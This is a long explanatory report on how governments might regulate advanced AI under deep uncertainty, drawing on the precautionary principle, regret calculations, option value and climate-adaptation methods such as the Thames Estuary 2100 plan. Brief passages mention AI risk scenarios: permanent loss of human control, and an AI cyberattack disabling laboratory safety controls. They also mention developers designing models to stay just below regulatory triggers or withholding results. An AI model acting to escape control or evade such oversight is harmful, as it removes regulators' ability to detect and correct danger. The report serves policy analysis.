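Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle lead "in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both carry risks. He thinks people overlook this partly because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains. A ban on more capable models might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, or software that would have closed security holes before criminals found them. A government that must forbid anything that might end in catastrophe would therefore have to forbid both the models and the ban.

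The philosopher Daniel Steel has proposed a solution, which is to use a version of the precautionary principle only if it does not also recommend against the precaution it supports. "Prevent any possible catastrophe" fails this test because restricting AI could also lead to a catastrophe, for example by delaying a vaccine. "Prevent a permanent loss of human control, where there is a credible account of how it could happen" might pass, since a delayed vaccine, however terrible the result, would not permanently end human control.

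A ban could also do permanent harm. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement could open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course opens more. Their coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules, but it could escalate to disrupting that country's AI project in other ways. Enforcement against a nuclear-armed country might risk the kind of disaster the agreement is meant to prevent.

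Existing models would remain available during a halt, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so much of the loss would come from delay and would grow with the length of the halt. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A halt of several decades would leave far more people without new treatments, so justifying it requires greater confidence that the danger is real.

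### What exactly should governments restrict?

A government that accepts the precautionary case still has to decide what to forbid. Nobody can measure before training whether a model will be superintelligent, so regulators need a substitute measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, so they chose a low limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can already download, took about four times the computation they would allow.

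Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, with more research when the evidence of harm is weak, public disclosure when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still. This works well for a pesticide, because scientists can study its effects while farmers use small amounts. Supporters of a moratorium doubt that evidence about superintelligence will build up so gradually, so they would set a low limit before they know where the danger begins. That would probably block some harmless models, and it might not stop every dangerous one.

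## Regret, option value and the case for a middle course

Decision theorists compare the mistakes of restricting too much and waiting too long by calculating regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy would have in the same circumstances. The calculation can favour a middle course, but the result depends heavily on whether warnings arrive and whether anyone can still act on them.

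### The minimax regret rule

The usual rule comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. For each possible state of the world, find the option with the smallest loss. Subtract that loss from the loss of every other option in the same state, which gives each option's regret. Then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in state s, the formula is:

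regret(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest loss that any option has in state s

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. A government can wait, restrict AI development now, or build the capacity to detect and respond to danger.

| Option | Loss if risk is small | Loss if risk is grave | Regret if small | Regret if grave | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
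| Restricting now | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Building capacity | 2 | 30 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Waiting is best if the risk is small, and restricting is best if it is grave. Building capacity is never the best choice, but at worst it costs only 20 more than the best choice, so someone following Savage's rule would pick it. It is a low-regret measure rather than a no-regret one, because the government spends 2 for nothing if the risk is small.

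Maximin ranks options only by their worst total loss. Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that if one scenario is disastrous under every option, tiny differences in loss within that scenario determine the choice. Regret excludes the part of the loss that no option could have avoided. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each loss between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did slightly better, with an average loss of 0.329 compared with 0.343 for maximin.

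### Expected loss and the value of information

If officials can agree on a probability, they can compare average losses instead. Let p be the chance that the risk is grave. At p = 30%, the expected losses are:

- Waiting: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30
- Restricting now: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31
- Building capacity: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.4

The expected losses are 100p for waiting, 40 − 30p for restricting and 2 + 28p for building capacity. Building capacity therefore has a lower expected loss than waiting when p is above 2/72, or about 3%, and a lower expected loss than restricting when p is below 38/58, or about 66%. An official who puts p at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 60% could both support building capacity.

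Capacity does well here because it provides information. If the government knew for certain which state it was in before acting, it would wait when the risk was small and restrict when it was grave, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it had to choose between waiting and restricting without that knowledge, its lowest expected loss would be 30. The difference, 27, is the expected value of perfect information, the largest loss the government should accept to learn which state it is in.

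Real tests are less reliable. The figure of 30 for capacity would result if it cost 2 and produced a warning in time in 80% of grave cases. The government would restrict and lose 10 in those cases and lose the full 100 in the other 20%, for a total of 2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30. At a 30% chance of grave risk, these imperfect warnings lower the expected loss from 30 to 8.4, excluding the cost of 2. They are therefore worth 21.6, far more than they cost.

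The example has no false alarms. If tests wrongly led the government to restrict in 10% of the cases where the risk was small, capacity would lose 6 in that state instead of 2. Capacity would then do better than waiting only if the chance of grave risk exceeded about 8%.

### When warnings fail

The case for capacity weakens as warnings become less reliable. If a fraction f of warnings fail, capacity's loss in the grave state is 12 + 90f. When f is above 38/90, or about 42%, that loss exceeds 50 and capacity's regret exceeds 40, so restricting now has the lower maximum regret.

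At a 30% chance of grave risk, however, capacity would still have the lowest expected loss, 16.4, even with a loss of 50. Two people who agree on every number in the table can therefore recommend different policies because they use different decision rules.

The severity of the harm matters even more. Suppose waiting loses 1,000 rather than 100 if the risk is grave. Capacity's loss in that state becomes 12 + 990f, which exceeds 50 once about 3.8% of warnings fail. Someone who fears a permanent catastrophe can therefore accept this method and still want restrictions now if they think a small share of warnings might fail.

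Evidence that stays unclear affects both columns of the table. If the risk is grave, a test that nobody can interpret is no better than a missed warning. If the risk is small, the government keeps paying for capacity without learning that it could stop. At 2 a year, the capacity costs 20 over ten years, although a ten-year restriction would also cost more than a one-year restriction. The table cannot show whether AI warnings do arrive in time, which is an empirical question.

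### Quasi-option value

In the table, the government chooses only once. In practice it can often take a small step, learn something and decide again. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this kind of choice for land that a developer might build on permanently. They found that a planner who expects to learn more has an extra reason to avoid an irreversible step. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step quasi-option value.

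OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a planner can keep or clear for farming. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that farming yields 60 in each of two periods, and that there is a 40% chance the forest contains valuable genetic material. The forest yields 20 in the first period. In the second, it yields 200 if it contains the material and 10 if it doesn't. The planner will learn which is true by the start of the second period.

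- Clear the forest now: 60 + 60 = 120
- Commit to keeping it for good: 20 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10 = 106
- Keep it now and decide later: 20 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = 136

A simple cost-benefit comparison of the first two options favours clearing the forest. Waiting is worth 16 more than clearing, and this difference is the quasi-option value. The planner doesn't have to be risk-averse to prefer waiting, because the calculation uses only averages. But if the planner would learn nothing by waiting, keeping the forest would be worth at most 106, and clearing it at once would be better.

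Option value varies a great deal in practice. The OECD describes research on tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price they put on committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

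Publishing the weights of an AI model is irreversible in this sense. A developer that holds them back for six months can still publish them. The delay is useful only if people learn about the model in the meantime and can act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, similarly argues that waiting keeps a company's choices open but doesn't build its ability to use them. A pilot project is valuable because it changes what the company can do when it decides later. A public testing institute likewise adds little if nobody has the legal power to act on its findings.

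Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But people learn about AI partly by using it, so delaying a release can also delay the evidence.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in one mathematical model. Scaling up a technology and waiting both produce information, but scaling up cannot be undone and waiting postpones the benefits. They prove that the best policy in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The result holds even if the company knows more than the regulator and ignores some of the harm to others.

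That is a strong argument for a middle course, but it assumes that the regulator starts with an agreed probability that the technology is harmful, which people facing deep uncertainty may not have. It also assumes that the regulator can change the cap at no cost.

### Rules can be irreversible too

The second assumption often fails. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Pollution can do permanent damage, which favours acting early. But companies that install equipment to comply with a rule cannot get their money back if the rule proves unnecessary, which favours waiting.

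In Pindyck's simplest model, the whole cost of a policy is sunk and the harm per unit of pollution drifts up or down unpredictably. An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the policy once the harm reached a certain level. Because the government can wait and see, it should hold out for a higher level, which is the ordinary one multiplied by γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend, then

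γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the yearly discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates from year to year. With r = 4% and σ = 20%, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as high before the government acts. With σ = 40% it must be about 3.7 times as high. This result gives the advocates of delay real support, but only for a harm that changes gradually and leaves time to respond.

Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) worked out more generally when the prospect of learning more later is a reason to do less now. A safeguard such as secure hardware might be worth 40 if the risk is grave and nothing if it is small, with a 50% chance of each. The government could buy it now for 8 or later for 10.

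If nobody will learn anything before the later date, the safeguard is worth 20 on average, so the government would buy it eventually. Buying now for 8 avoids paying 10 later, so buying now is worthwhile. If the government will learn the truth before then, an early purchase saves 10 half the time and is wasted the other half. The average saving is 5, which is less than the price of 8, so the government should wait.

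Epstein's condition concerns how the value of a little more early action varies with what people later believe. If that value is a concave function of the belief, better information should lead to less early action. Concave means that the average value across a spread of beliefs is lower than the value at the average belief, as 5 is lower than 10 here. If the function is convex, better information should lead to more early action. If it is neither, whether better information leads to more or less early action depends on the details.

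The safeguard's value is concave because the government can always buy one later for 10. If it couldn't, a safeguard bought now would be worth 20 on average whether or not the truth was about to come out, and the prospect of learning would be no reason to wait. Much of the disagreement about AI is therefore about what a late safeguard would cost. Supporters of waiting expect the cost to be tolerable, while supporters of restriction fear that no safeguard may be available by then.

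When both kinds of irreversibility are present, we can't tell from theory alone which matters more. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) describes how a government deciding on greenhouse gases may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be wasted. According to Pindyck, Kolstad's earlier work found that faster learning favours lower emissions now if policy has no sunk cost, but that the effect is ambiguous if the cost is even partly sunk.

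Whether to act early also depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied substances whose harm builds up with use. In their model, expecting better science justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as the dislike of risk. They call this condition restrictive but plausible. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than such results suggest.

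Climate economists have tried to calculate whether it is better to act early or wait. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. Studies using realistic climate figures usually find that permanent damage matters more than sunk costs, which supports taxing carbon soon. AI policymakers have no trusted model for such calculations, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out about forecasts of catastrophe.

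A government can make its rules easier to reverse. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it could increase flexibility. An expiry date could give an AI rule the same flexibility, though it helps less if companies have spent heavily on complying.

### Objections to minimax regret

The best-known objection is that the choice can depend on options nobody would pick. Suppose warnings fail a little more often than in the table, so that capacity loses 45 if the risk is grave. Its largest regret is then 35, still below the 40 for restricting. Now someone proposes shutting down the whole AI industry, which would lose 90 if the risk is small and 2 if it is grave.

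Nobody following the rule would choose the shutdown, since its largest regret is 90. But including it as an option lowers the smallest possible loss in the grave state from 10 to 2, which raises capacity's largest regret to 43. The largest regret for restricting stays at 40, so restricting becomes the recommended choice. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a public project could exploit this. A lobbyist could do the same with an extreme proposal. Anderson and Zachary add that comparing options two at a time can produce a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

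Defenders of the rule reply that a new option can change the choice between existing ones only if it does better than all of them in at least one state. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this protects the rule against decoys, which are inferior options added to make another look good. The shutdown is different because it shows that a smaller loss was attainable. Someone who wants to stay close to the best attainable result may reasonably take that into account, if a shutdown really was feasible.

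Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that the standard decision rules all require a finished table of options and states, so how people draw up the table matters whichever rule they use. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because adding the shutdown would leave the expected losses of the other three options unchanged. Officials who use minimax regret therefore have a particular reason to agree on which options are feasible before calculating anything.

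Critics also object that the rule ignores probabilities. With the original table, it selects capacity whether the chance of grave risk is 0.1% or 90%. At 0.1%, waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 and capacity about 2. At 90%, restricting has an expected loss of 13 and capacity 27.2. Savage came to reject the approach. In a 1971 preface to *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and argued for personal probabilities instead.

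The usual reply is that under deep uncertainty there is no agreed probability to use. Anderson and Zachary add that a public body may prefer a clear procedure that doesn't expose it to charges of favouritism. But they also show that doing without probabilities still leaves the planner with arbitrary choices. If a plan has n quantities to adjust, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner lists. A plan that sets two quantities may therefore depend on only three scenarios, and replacing one of them could change the plan. One way to check for this is to search over many futures by computer.

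People who disagree about probabilities often agree on a range, and a planner can apply the rule within that range. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes a version in which the planner sets upper and lower limits on the probabilities and chooses the policy whose largest average regret within those limits is smallest. If everyone accepts that the chance of grave risk is at most 2%, the average regret in the original table can reach 1.8 for waiting and 2.36 for building capacity, so the government should wait. If they agree only that it is at most 20%, the figures are 18 and 5.6, and the government should build capacity.

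## Robust decision making and adaptive pathways in climate planning

People who face deep uncertainty may not agree even on a range of probabilities, and a table with two states of the world leaves out most of what could differ. Climate planners have two methods for this situation. In robust decision making, analysts test a plan in dozens or thousands of simulated futures to find where it fails. With adaptive pathways, planners work out in advance what could replace a measure once it stops working, and how early they would have to decide.

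### How robust decision making works

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts there had argued since the 1980s about combat simulations that nobody could check against reality. In the new method, an analyst runs such a model many times on different assumptions to see which decisions hold up, rather than treating it as a forecast.

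*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, a comparison of planning methods, describes a cycle that planners repeat until they have a plan that performs acceptably in as many futures as possible. Suppose a water company is planning a reservoir (the numbers are invented):

1. Frame the decision. The company and its customers agree on a goal, the available measures, the main uncertainties and a computer model that connects them. The goal here is to meet demand in at least 95% of years.
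2. Run the plan through many futures. Each future is a set of assumptions, such as 8% less rain, fast population growth and a reservoir that opens three years late. The company simulates 1,000 of them, and the plan misses its goal in 200.
3. Find the conditions in which it fails. A statistical program looks for a short description of the failures. "Rainfall drops by more than 10% and the reservoir is late" fits 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of those. The description therefore captures 75% of all the failures, and 83% of the futures it fits are failures.
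4. Amend the plan. The company might add water recycling that starts only if rainfall drops, and run the simulations again.
5. Compare the trade-offs. The company sets the cost of each version against the failures it prevents.

The last step reintroduces probability, but only for the conditions that affect the decision. If recycling costs 10 million euros and saves 60 million when rainfall drops and the reservoir is late, it pays on average as long as the chance of both happening together is above one in six.

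The company chose which futures to simulate, and including more dry ones would have produced more failures, so the 200 failures do not mean that the plan has a 20% chance of failing.

Analysts also need a way to rank plans. A common one is to set a limit on regret and count the futures in which each plan stays within it:

robustness = number of futures in which regret is within the limit ÷ number of futures tested

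Minimax regret is based only on a plan's worst future, whereas this measure gives every future equal weight. Equal weighting suits a water company, which can recover from a bad year, but it suits decisions about catastrophe less well because a plan could score 99% and be ruinous in the remaining 1% of futures.

RAND researchers used an early form of the method to compare carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. A computer search produced 1,611 sets of values that differed as much as possible while still reproducing the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Across these futures, mid-century emissions varied by up to a factor of ten. A tax alone did best if climate damage was small and businesses took up new technology easily. In most other cases a tax combined with subsidies did better, and where it came second it did only slightly worse. The researchers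 then ran a computer search for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

### Water supply in California

The El Dorado Irrigation District supplies water in the foothills of the Sierra Nevada. In *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*, Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013) worked with the district to test its long-term plan in more than 50 futures that differed in climate, urban growth and whether important new water supplies became available. The plan was highly reliable if the historical climate continued and the district carried out everything it intended.

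The district's water plan was much weaker if the climate changed or the new supplies were in doubt. In the east of the district, it could fail even with the new supplies, in conditions only slightly drier than the historical record. This finding is more useful to a water manager than another rainfall forecast because it shows that the east has little margin, whether or not anyone can agree on how dry California will become. More efficient water use in towns and larger reservoirs removed some, but not all, of the weaknesses.

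A much larger study covered the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, whose 2010 plan allocated resources over 25 years and called for the district to revisit them over time. According to *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning*, the analysts ran an enhanced version of the district's own planning model over many thousands of cases. They described how the district could monitor the investments it had already chosen but, according to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, didn't formally develop alternative strategies to compare. The study gave the district a list of conditions to watch, which it needs if it intends to revise its plan.

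### How adaptive pathways work

Robust decision making gives planners less guidance on what to do after a plan fails. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat addressed this in 2013 with a method they called dynamic adaptive policy pathways.

Planners start by finding the conditions under which a measure stops meeting its goal, which they call its adaptation tipping point. A sea wall might protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 cm. Engineers can work out this limit without a climate forecast, and need projections only to estimate when the sea will reach it. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, the wall lasts 100 years, and at 10 mm a year it lasts 50.

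Next, planners draw a map of the measures that could follow. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* gives an invented example in which the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it:

- Actions A and D would meet the targets for the next 100 years in every climate scenario.
- Action B would work for only about five years, after which the planners would have to switch to one of the others.
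- Action C would last 100 years in every scenario except one, in which they would again have to switch.

If C is much cheaper than A, a town could sensibly start with C and watch for the one bad scenario. B might be worthwhile if the town needs five years to raise the money for A. The map also shows lock-in. If building B used up the land that D requires, the map would have no line from B to D, and the town would know this before it started building.

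To decide when to switch, planners choose signposts (developments to monitor) and triggers (values at which an agreed action starts). Researchers increasingly combine adaptive pathways with robust decision making because the failure conditions that the latter identifies are very similar to tipping points.

### The lead-time rule

A trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, describe how planners in London dealt with this. For each measure they estimated the threshold at which the city would need it and how long it would take to put in place, and then counted back to a decision point. With an allowance for slow detection, the rule is:

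latest decision date = expected failure date − time needed to build the successor − detection margin

The margin is necessary because planners tend to watch a multi-year average, which smooths out yearly fluctuations but lags behind the trend. If a quantity rises steadily, its average over the last n years equals its value (n − 1)/2 years ago, so a ten-year average crosses a threshold four and a half years late.

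The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that keeps storm tides out of central London, closes far more often in some years than in others. In *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes counts more than 221 closures since 1982, 50 of them in 2013–14. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, considers an average of 50 closures a year the most the barrier can sustain. Judging by 2013–14 alone would have suggested that the barrier had reached its limit, but waiting for a long-run average to reach 50 would reveal the problem years late.

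The failure date is uncertain too. Where a late replacement would be disastrous, it makes sense to count back from the earliest plausible date, although planners may then have to commit before they know which replacement they need.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Environment Agency and its partners published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The Thames Barrier and 330 km of other defences protect 1.42 million people and property worth over £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

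The planners began with the limits of London's existing flood defences. They initially tested their options against a deliberately pessimistic rise of up to 4.2 metres in extreme water levels by 2100. Further modelling during the project reduced the upper limit to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 0.9 metres. Reeder and Ranger report that an improved version of the present barrier would cope with about 2.3 metres. A rise of around 5 metres would make it difficult to protect London in its current form, and people might have to leave some areas.

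If the city had committed itself at the start to a defence against 4.2 metres, it would have paid for protection against a rise that the project's own scientists soon considered too high. The plan instead begins with maintaining and raising the existing walls, which extends the life of the system under any of the later options. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out the thresholds before which each upgrade must be complete:

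| Upgrade | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | The water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend-on-Sea |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average |
| Improve or replace the barrier | The water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year exceeds 6.5 metres at the barrier |

The limit of 50 closures exists because the barrier needs time out of use for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let the agency admit higher tides, so it can close the gates less often.

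The agency checks ten indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. It expects to change the dates of the upgrades but not the heights of the walls, which makes each revision fairly simple.

### How the dates have moved

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moves the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the barrier was closing more often, which meant that the upstream walls might have to be higher sooner. Sea level was rising about as fast as the plan had assumed, so there was no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the barrier.

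The agency also brought forward the decision about the barrier itself, from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It kept every option open because their costs and benefits now looked much closer. One option is to store flood water on marshes beside the river. The original planners had rejected this after detailed modelling but kept it among the options, which turned out to be worthwhile.

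The agency also now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream walls, up from five. The walls must be ready by 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030, or earlier once construction time is included.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), senior officials had told ministers this because the Environment Agency was using the gates more than expected. A new barrier could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. The German development agency GIZ (2024) gives a similar estimate of 20 to 30 years for a major change to the Thames defences.

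The table applies the lead-time rule to each set of dates, with 30 years for the new barrier and no margin for slow detection.

| Basis | Replacement needed by | Latest decision date | Official deadline for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 plan | 2070 | 2040 | 2050 |
| 2023 revision | 2070 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Officials' view in 2026 | 2050 to 2060 | 2020 to 2030 | 2040 |

The original deadline was safe only if London could build a new barrier in 20 years. The 2023 revision corrected this but left no margin for delay. If the officials are right, the last safe date for a decision is at best four years away and may already have passed. Deciding in 2040 would then leave London with a worn-out barrier for 10 to 20 years.

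The newer dates are unofficial and come from a single newspaper story, which IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* and the other trade reports repeat. The agency has said publicly only that it is assessing options to upgrade or replace the barrier.

Still, the episode shows a weakness in the choice of triggers. The trigger for replacing the barrier is a water level, because the planners expected rising water to make it inadequate. But the officials are worried about wear, and sea-level measurements could match the projections every year without revealing it. The number of closures did indicate wear, but the agency had tied that number to raising the upstream walls. According to Rosanes, some of the agency's own staff doubt they can raise those walls as planned, because so many landowners are involved.

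### Do these methods improve decisions?

There is little evidence on whether these methods improve decisions. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* cites an evaluation of the step that finds the conditions under which a policy fails. Users found the results easy to understand and liked being able to see the trade-offs. That is encouraging, but users' opinions of the analysis are weak evidence of whether they then made better choices.

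Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote a finding that "very little work has been done" to evaluate how planners use adaptive pathways and whether they help. Pieter Bloemen works on the Dutch Delta Programme and Tim Reeder worked on the Thames plan, so they had no motive to play down the evidence. A proper test would be hard to arrange because it would take decades and nobody can compare London with an otherwise identical city that built a new barrier in 2012.

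Uptake is also difficult to judge. The Dutch programme and the Thames plan are the usual examples, and New York's climate panel recommended the approach. England's national flood strategy now advises all flood authorities to use it, but following that advice with a full analysis is expensive. Robust decision making needs a detailed computer model, which many local bodies cannot afford, and the El Dorado study was partly an attempt to show that a simpler version could work. Pathways are less demanding, and Reeder and Ranger think planners can sketch a first map quickly from expert judgement.

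Critics also worry that a series of small steps makes it easy to put off a large one. In the press article *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the "wait-and-see attitude" to the Thames Barrier and points out that London took 31 years to build the present one after the flood of 1953. A more relaxed view in the same article is that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, which is still earlier than 2070, if the agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and raised the walls.

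Delay can also make the larger change harder. In roughly the first decade of the plan, the number of people in the area it covers rose by 14%, and the value of their homes by 61%. Good defences attract building, which makes it more expensive to give land back to the river. Hall, Harvey and Manning, in *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, looked ahead to 2300 and identified two points at which raising walls and moving gates would no longer be enough. At the first, London would need pumps to drain the Thames. At the second, it would have to close the river off permanently and pump out its entire flow. London can act on every trigger in a plan that ends in 2100 and still be badly placed for either change.

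Reeder and Ranger acknowledge that delay can leave people exposed or lead to expensive repairs to old structures. The Thames project weighed these drawbacks against the benefits of delay and found that cheap early measures were a worthwhile way to gain time. This reasoning is sound as long as somebody makes the large decision when it is due. Neither method can force a government to spend £20 billion, and a plan with several later options always gives the government a reason to wait for one more review.

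### Applying the methods to AI

So far, work on AI policy has mostly used the ideas behind these methods without the simulations. The fullest attempt is Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), which argues that the safety policies of leading AI developers concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens if prevention fails. Each trigger in these policies applies inside one company and usually to one type of hazard. If a cyberattack by an AI system also disabled the safety controls in a biology laboratory, no policy would indicate who should act first, and the companies, cloud providers and government agencies involved might be discussing that question for the first time.

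Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. To discourage empty promises, companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The idea of testing plans against many futures, including some that nobody thinks likely, comes from robust decision making.

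A rough version of the full method can also be applied to the invented figures used earlier for a government that builds the capacity to detect danger. If the risk is grave, the government's expected loss is 12 + f(D − 10), where D is the loss when nobody stops the harm and f is the share of warnings that fail. Setting D at 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 and f at 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% gives 16 futures. Any loss above 50 counts as a failure.

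Capacity fails in 10 of the 16 futures. It fails whenever D is 1,000 or more, and also when D is 300 and at least 20% of warnings fail. If the government pays 3 more for a second team of testers who catch half of the missed warnings, the plan fails in 8 futures, 7 of which have a D of 1,000 or more. Better testing helps, but if the harm could be very severe, the government also needs a way to limit the damage after a warning has failed.

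### Obstacles

The exercise is easy because the formula is made up. The Thames planners had measured tides and engineers who knew how high the walls were. AI policymakers have no trusted model, which is a serious problem for robust decision making because it assumes that the parties broadly agree on the system they are studying, even if they disagree about the numbers. Analysts have sometimes dealt with this problem by using several rival models. Researchers studying home-grown terrorism, for example, built three models on competing explanations of it and looked for policies that worked in all of them. Someone could do the same with rival accounts of AI risk, though people who dismiss one of the accounts as science fiction may not accept the result.

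AI also changes much faster than a river. The Environment Agency reviews its plan every five years, while leading AI models improve noticeably within months. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law and testers need six months to confirm that a model has a dangerous capability. By the lead-time rule, the legislature must start two and a half years before the capability appears, and nobody can forecast AI that far ahead with any confidence. Shortening the lead time is more practical. If a regulator already has the legal power to act and a trained staff, the two years might shrink to weeks. Mengesha's registry could help, since the filings would show which responses are slow and who is waiting for whom.

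The most awkward difference from climate planning is that AI developers react to the plan, whereas the sea doesn't. They can design a model to stay just below a threshold, or withhold a result that would set off a trigger. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers because vagueness gives them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. He also admits that a company could file an impressive plan that it has neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

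Uncertainty about where the danger threshold lies makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups could avoid a simulated climate catastrophe if everyone contributed enough money. When nobody knew exactly where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. He thinks AI developers are in the same position, and that telling one another beforehand how they would respond would make each more willing to accept the disadvantages of caution.

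## The view that governments should first build knowledge and capacity

For AI, governments lack most of the knowledge and legal powers that the Thames planners could rely on. Some researchers conclude that governments should acquire these now and decide later how strictly to regulate. Unlike most advocates of waiting, these researchers want some binding duties at once, but only to document, disclose and report, not limits on what developers may build.

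Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, make this case in "Radical Optionality", based mostly on what governments will need to be able to do. The computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reach a similar position in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" by examining where the evidence comes from.

### Radical optionality

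Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build "transformative AI" within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
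4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

The fourth assumption is that the lead-time rule applies to institutions. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share results, and draft powers that are flexible and lawful. If this takes five years and transformative AI could arrive in four, the government is already late, even if the most likely date is much further off. Institutions also tend to misjudge exponential growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, or about ninefold in ten years.

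Winter and Bullock recommend that governments:

- require developers to publish non-sensitive information and to report sensitive information to a government office, and later have auditors check it
- protect employees who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken the law
- set up secure channels for sharing information within and between governments
- write rules and definitions that a regulator can update quickly
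- test models themselves and support independent testers
- set security standards that protect model weights from theft
- hire more experts than current rules require, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency
- avoid blocking state AI laws before a federal framework exists

The whistleblower proposal is meant to protect employees who warn about dangerous but legal conduct. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and without breaking any law. In many places, an employee who raised the alarm might then have had no legal protection.

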